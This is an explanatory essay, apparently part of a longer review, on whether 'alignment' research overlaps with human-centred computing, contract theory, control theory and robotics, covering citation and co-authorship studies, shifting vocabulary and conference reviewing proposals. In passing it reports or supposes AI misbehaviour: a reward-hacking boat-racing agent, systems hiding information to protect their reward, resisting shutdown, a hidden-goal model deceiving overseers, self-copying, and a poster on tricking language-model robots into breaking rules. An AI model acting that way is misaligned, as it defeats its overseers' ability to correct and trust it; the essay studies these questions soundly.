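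Relabelling is easier to test, because NSF publishes the abstracts of the projects it funds. Suppose ten of 100 new awards in one programme mention alignment, up from none a decade earlier. Somebody could delete the word from those ten abstracts and ask specialists to match each to its investigator's earlier papers. Eight matches would mean that most of the increase was relabelling or modest extension, while only two would mean that the research itself had changed. In that case, the dates of the investigators' papers would show whether the change came before or after the grant.

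## Do the communities read and understand one another?

When a problem gets a new name, researchers who know it only by that name may miss the older work on it. *HCC Is All You Need* (Gilbert, 2024) argues that alignment is just a type of human-centred computing (HCC), the study of how to fit technology to people. HCC researchers have spent over 40 years on questions such as which people a designer has in mind, how to find out what they want, how stable their wishes are and whether a technology is good for them. Gilbert wants alignment researchers to use these findings instead of "re-inventing them under new names", and suggests that we may not need the word "alignment" at all.

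The argument is strongest for questions about whose wishes count and how to ask about them, and weaker for technical questions, such as how far a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward. Architects and structural engineers both want buildings that suit the people inside, but an engineer can't learn how thick to make a beam from an architecture textbook. Gilbert also limits the claim to the "sensible kind" of alignment, meaning systems that respect people's intentions and values. MIRI's question about agents that resist being switched off has no obvious predecessor in HCC.

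Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, think a common name is useful. They describe misalignment as the general form of many problems that "go by different names in AI research", including reward hacking, biased hiring algorithms, the shutdown problem and combining several people's preferences. They also point to a close parallel in economics, the principal–agent problem, which Shapiro and Shachter took as their starting point in 2002.

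An employer can't write a contract that covers everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver during a hurricane or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program went round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. The reasons for the gaps are similar too:

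| Why contracts leave things out | Why reward functions do |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The designer didn't foresee a side effect |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court couldn't verify what happened | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the goal |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
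| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | The designer expects a third party to fill them |
| One side hides information to protect its position | An advanced system might hide information to keep its reward from changing |

The parallel between employees and AI systems is limited, because an employee has interests of their own and an AI system has only the objective its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict still arises once designers have trained a system on the wrong reward, since the system can then score well on that reward while leaving people worse off. They also draw on legal scholarship to propose that AI systems learn from law and culture how to fill gaps in their instructions. Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply the missing terms.

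### What should the citations look like?

Neither paper predicts citation patterns, but the two views suggest different ones. Suppose an alignment researcher publishes a method for finding out what users want, and ten older HCC papers cover the same ground. If Gilbert is right, the new paper will cite few of them, and so will later papers, because their authors search for "alignment". If the common name works as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hope, papers on fairness, shutdown and preferences should increasingly cite one another, and economists too. A test should compare papers on the same problem, since groups that study different things have little reason to cite each other.

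Individual papers support both views. The InstructGPT paper left out the pioneers of preference-based reinforcement learning, but Kaufmann and colleagues list Wirth's survey of that field as related to their own. Economists have started to read about RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that RLHF "turns alignment into an economics problem", and covers the link between reward models and the Borda count. Some researchers close to Gilbert's field have also adopted "alignment", the word he would drop. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues used the term to frame their review of over 400 papers from human–computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, and found that unclear definitions hinder collaboration between these fields.

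Examples like these are easy to find for either side, so larger counts would be better evidence.

### Who writes papers with whom?

The largest count concerns AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics here means research on bias, fairness and accountability, mostly in systems people already use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in 12 conference series, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They excluded anyone with only one paper in the set and linked the remaining 4,564 people by co-authorship.

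Roytburg and Miller found that in 83.1% of co-authorship links, both authors worked in safety or both worked in ethics. Chains of co-authors between the two groups were also longer than chance would suggest. Five links or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The method produces some of this separation. It assigns authors to a side by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, tend to end up on the same side. About half the authors in the network had used both kinds of keyword. The published percentages are consistent with one another if the calculation either puts each of these authors on one side or leaves them out, and both choices hide some of the mixing.

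Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the sides depends on a small elite, because 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains connecting the sides. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, which is common in research networks and has little to do with safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's study measures collaboration, so it doesn't show whether the communities read one another's work. They chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that people can learn from the work of others they never write with.

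Also, none of the study's 12 conference series specialises in robotics, control or human–robot interaction. Even a perfect count of citations between safety and ethics would not measure citations between safety and robotics. Safety and ethics researchers disagree publicly about which harms matter most, whereas safety researchers and roboticists may not know each other's work.

No published study seems to have counted citations between AI safety and robotics or control theory. The closest study from the robotics side is *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (2025), which uses the Scopus database to chart publications, countries and keywords. It shows publications growing steadily since 2000 and rising sharply from 2017. Alignment research grew in the same years, but this doesn't show that researchers in the two fields read each other's work.

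### Where the reviews draw their boundaries

Literature reviews give some indication of how much the fields share. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) analysed which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. One of the four clusters they found was safe reinforcement learning, which deals with keeping an agent within constraints in an uncertain environment and with mathematical questions such as stability and convergence. They write that this "directly mirrors the principles of control theory", and they see AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering.

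Control theorists would certainly recognise these problems, but similar vocabulary doesn't show that anyone read the older work. The search may have favoured this result, because it selected papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and robustness is one of control theory's main subjects. It also ended in November 2023, before most of the robotics papers with alignment vocabulary taken from language models appeared.

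The same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, later compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They found that both groups write about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but ethics papers focus more on injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more on risks from capabilities AI may develop. The researchers warn that groups which share conferences but keep to their own agendas may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them. Gilbert raises a similar concern, but this study did not test it because it analysed titles and abstracts rather than reference lists.

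Their safety papers include work from the Safe Robotics Lab, which Jaime Fisac runs at Princeton. However, they excluded papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, and control theorists often publish such papers.

Reviews of value alignment exclude even more of the older fields. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, limited their search to papers that Scopus classes as computer science, because "value alignment" also matched irrelevant papers from engineering and mathematics. They then removed papers that used "values" in a sense unrelated to ethics or society. These choices were sensible for their purpose, but they would probably have excluded a paper on inferring a controller's cost function.

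In the 172 papers that remained, McKinlay and colleagues found varied and often shallow definitions. Some papers use "value alignment" to mean coordinating objective functions, a usage the reviewers trace to the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Another uses it to mean choosing between social norms. The reviewers had looked for papers that tried to define the term, so the rest of the literature is presumably vaguer.

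Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 widely cited papers and found that most never define values and rely on people's preferences instead. Their sample made this likely, because they chose it from papers that cite four works on learning from human preferences, including Christiano's paper on Atari games and the InstructGPT paper. Starting with Russell's essays might have yielded more discussion of values, while starting with Kalman's control problem would have yielded hardly any.

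Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, narrowed 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of language-processing research to 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour. Three annotators labelled each paper's goal, and their most common label was "underspecified". They read only titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may be clearer in the main text. The annotators also noticed that key terms, including "values", "safety" and "fairness", changed meaning from paper to paper, even within this one field.

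### A community with its own institutions

AI safety researchers might not know the older fields partly because of how they entered their own. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a social science study by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), describes a community that grew out of several overlapping groups. One was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Others were concerned with humanity's long-term future and with risks to its survival.

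Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold this community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and keeps up with research through papers posted on the same forums. This student could become an expert on alignment without meeting a control theorist.

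The account fits MIRI better than Berkeley, where Russell, Abbeel and Dragan already knew the older literature on inverse reinforcement learning and robotics.

Smart and colleagues quote a stronger claim from the 2024 paper, that the safety community has converged on a few technical solutions that "do not engage with work" outside its boundaries. Ahmed is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent evidence for the claim.

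Publishing habits add to the separation. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted papers up to 2019, when value alignment was still a small topic. It noted that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only on preprint sites and blogs, which made ideas harder to share and "reinventing more likely". *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that language-processing researchers now have the same complaint about newcomers who study the inner workings of models.

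The article also reports why safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, that they don't publish at machine learning conferences. They said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, added that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the community the article criticises.

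None of these sources measures how often safety researchers reinvent existing ideas. Reinvention also happens in older fields, and new vocabulary or online forums don't always explain it. Bradley and Terry rediscovered Zermelo's equation without either being a factor.

### Four words that mislead

Researchers who do read each other's papers can still misunderstand them, because the fields share words that mean different things.

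| Word | In control, robotics or reinforcement learning | In writing about AI safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The total reward a system can expect from a state onwards | Something a person cares about, or a moral principle |
| Control | Choosing a system's inputs so that it behaves as specified | People's ability to keep authority over an AI system |
| Safety | The system never breaks a stated constraint | The system does little or no harm |
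| Alignment | Often a match between two technical things, such as two coordinate frames | The system pursues what its users, designers or society intend |

*Value.* Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use this word in two ways in their opening paragraph. A reward function gives "the value" of each state and action, and the alignment problem arises when that function differs from what people "actually value". An ethicist might read that a robot's value function has changed and conclude that the robot now has a different goal. The robot from earlier earns 10 for reaching its charging dock, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it is on a square with a value of 9 and a box blocks its path, adding two moves, the square's value falls to about 7.3, but the robot's goal stays the same.

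Norbert Wiener worked on feedback in control systems but also wrote about authority. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his 1960 warning about "the dominance of the machine". Control theorists call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. A proof that an AI model is controllable in this sense would hold even if the inputs came from someone with no right to direct it, so a policymaker might misread the proof as good news about human oversight.

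A single paper can also use both meanings. In their 2025 review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "optimal control" in the engineering sense. They also call one category of risk "lack of control enforcement", and one of their examples of it is InstructGPT, a system trained to follow instructions.

*Safety.* A control theorist may call a delivery robot safe if it always stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle. Someone who reads "provably safe" as "harmless" would be wrong, because the robot could meet this condition while delivering bleach to a toddler. A control theorist could make the opposite mistake about a chatbot. Developers who cut its rate of harmful replies from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 will call it safer, but a control theorist could object that, at a million replies a day, it still breaks the constraint against harmful replies 100 times a day.

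In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a broad definition of AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find this definition simple and appealing, but argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were something else. Engineers keep to a narrower subject. For example, the committee behind the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) did not focus on chatbots, though it accepted that they can cause harm.

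Misreading the word "alignment" can affect regulation as well as research. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent". An official worried about an AI system copying itself to other computers might order an alignment audit and receive a report on whether the system treats demographic groups equally. Both are reasonable to test, but they require different methods and experts.

### One day in Philadelphia

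Some researchers have tried to deal with these differences in person. In February 2025 Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania hosted a workshop for researchers funded by the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems. According to its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of them came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, which use mathematics to check that a system meets its specification. The organisers therefore also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language models.

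The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists a mixed programme. Claire Tomlin spoke about learning certificates of safety, and Hanlin Zhang about why strong watermarks for AI output are impossible. Andrea Bajcsy had a poster on extending safety beyond collision avoidance, and Alexander Robey had one on tricking robots that run on language models into breaking their rules. The shared word at this meeting was "safety", and only one of the 21 short talks had a form of "align" in its title, Sandhya Saisubramanian's on "aligning agent and human norms".

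One working group tried to define it and found no single definition. Its members sorted the meanings they had heard into three kinds:

- *Safety in terms of states:* a drone never hits the ceiling.
- *Safety against adversaries:* a network still works when somebody tampers with its input.
- *Safety for people:* a system can explain what it will do and where its limits are, so that the people around it can judge the risk.

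A system can pass the first two tests and still seem unsafe to the people who use it. What safety means also depends on the type of system. In a programming language, it can mean that a program never confuses a number with a piece of text. For generative AI it can mean no invented facts, and for an aircraft, no collisions. The group also agreed that context determines how much harm an action does. If a robot spills water in a laboratory, the spill is a nuisance, but in the home of somebody who needs care it may cause a fall.

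The participants proposed shared benchmarks, so that each community could test its methods on the others' problems. They also argued that AI safety needs machine learning theorists, developers of large models, specialists in formal methods, and researchers who study how people interact with AI. The meeting was invitation-only and lasted one day, and nobody seems to have checked whether the participants later cited or worked with one another. The National Science Foundation has since archived the funding call that brought most of the participants together.

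### Separate reviewers or mixed panels?

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, want to reduce the confusion by changing how researchers write and how conferences review. They think anyone who uses the term "AI alignment" should say what is being aligned and what it is being aligned to. They find three main answers in the machine learning literature:

| Goal | What researchers want to align | To what |
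|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, together with their social setting | An outside ethical standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, very capable systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

Progress towards one goal can set back another. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, which could help a model with a hidden goal deceive the people who oversee it.

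Authors could state in one sentence what is being aligned to what, which would help readers in robotics as much as those in other fields and keep them from mistaking the work for a claim about AI takeovers. Bhat's group could write that it aligns a robot's weights on health and time with the player's. HARP-VLA could state that it aligns a network's representation of robot videos with its representation of human ones.

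Jha and colleagues also recommend that major conferences create separate tracks for different kinds of alignment, each with its own reviewers. They argue that the groups have different expertise, so someone who audits hiring software may not be able to judge a proof about a hypothetical superhuman agent, and may reject it as speculative. They cite Roytburg and Miller in support, but describe that study as an analysis of citation patterns, when it analysed co-authorship.

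Roytburg and Miller draw the opposite conclusion from their own results. They recommend joint tracks, workshops where technical and social scientists have to write together, and mixed review panels. Jha and colleagues call this premature, because nobody has yet established whether the groups' goals are compatible.

They answer three objections to their view:

- *The disagreements are only about values, or one broad concept of alignment covers them all.* They reply that no single goal can cover two others if a step towards one is a step away from the other. They add that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.
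- *The goals rarely conflict in practice.* They find this more plausible, and agree that filtering training data, for example, can serve several goals at once. But they think anyone who believes the goals are broadly compatible has to argue for it. The same could be said of their own position, since most of the conflicts they describe are possibilities that nobody has measured.
- *The claim needs data.* They reply that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can measure conflicts between them, and suggest testing whether methods that reduce invented facts also improve abilities that would help a model scheme. This is a fair defence of the definitions. It is a weaker defence of separate reviewer pools, which would change how conferences work now.

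If conferences sort alignment papers by goal and choose reviewers who already share that goal, authors will also be less likely to hear about similar work from older fields before they publish. A roboticist is the reviewer most likely to notice that a new method for learning from rankings resembles one from 2011, and a specialist in voting is the most likely to recognise a Borda count.

The three goals also suit robotics poorly. A car that learns how one passenger likes to be driven would probably belong under task reliability, but success in that category means doing what the developers intend, while this car is supposed to do what the passenger intends. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that other concepts of alignment exist and make their recommendation on reviewers with "a notable degree of caution".

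A conference could test the two proposals against each other. It could give a random half of its alignment papers an extra reviewer from robotics, control theory or social choice, and count how often that reviewer identifies an earlier result that the authors and the other reviewers missed. The count would also provide some of the missing data on how well alignment researchers know the older fields.
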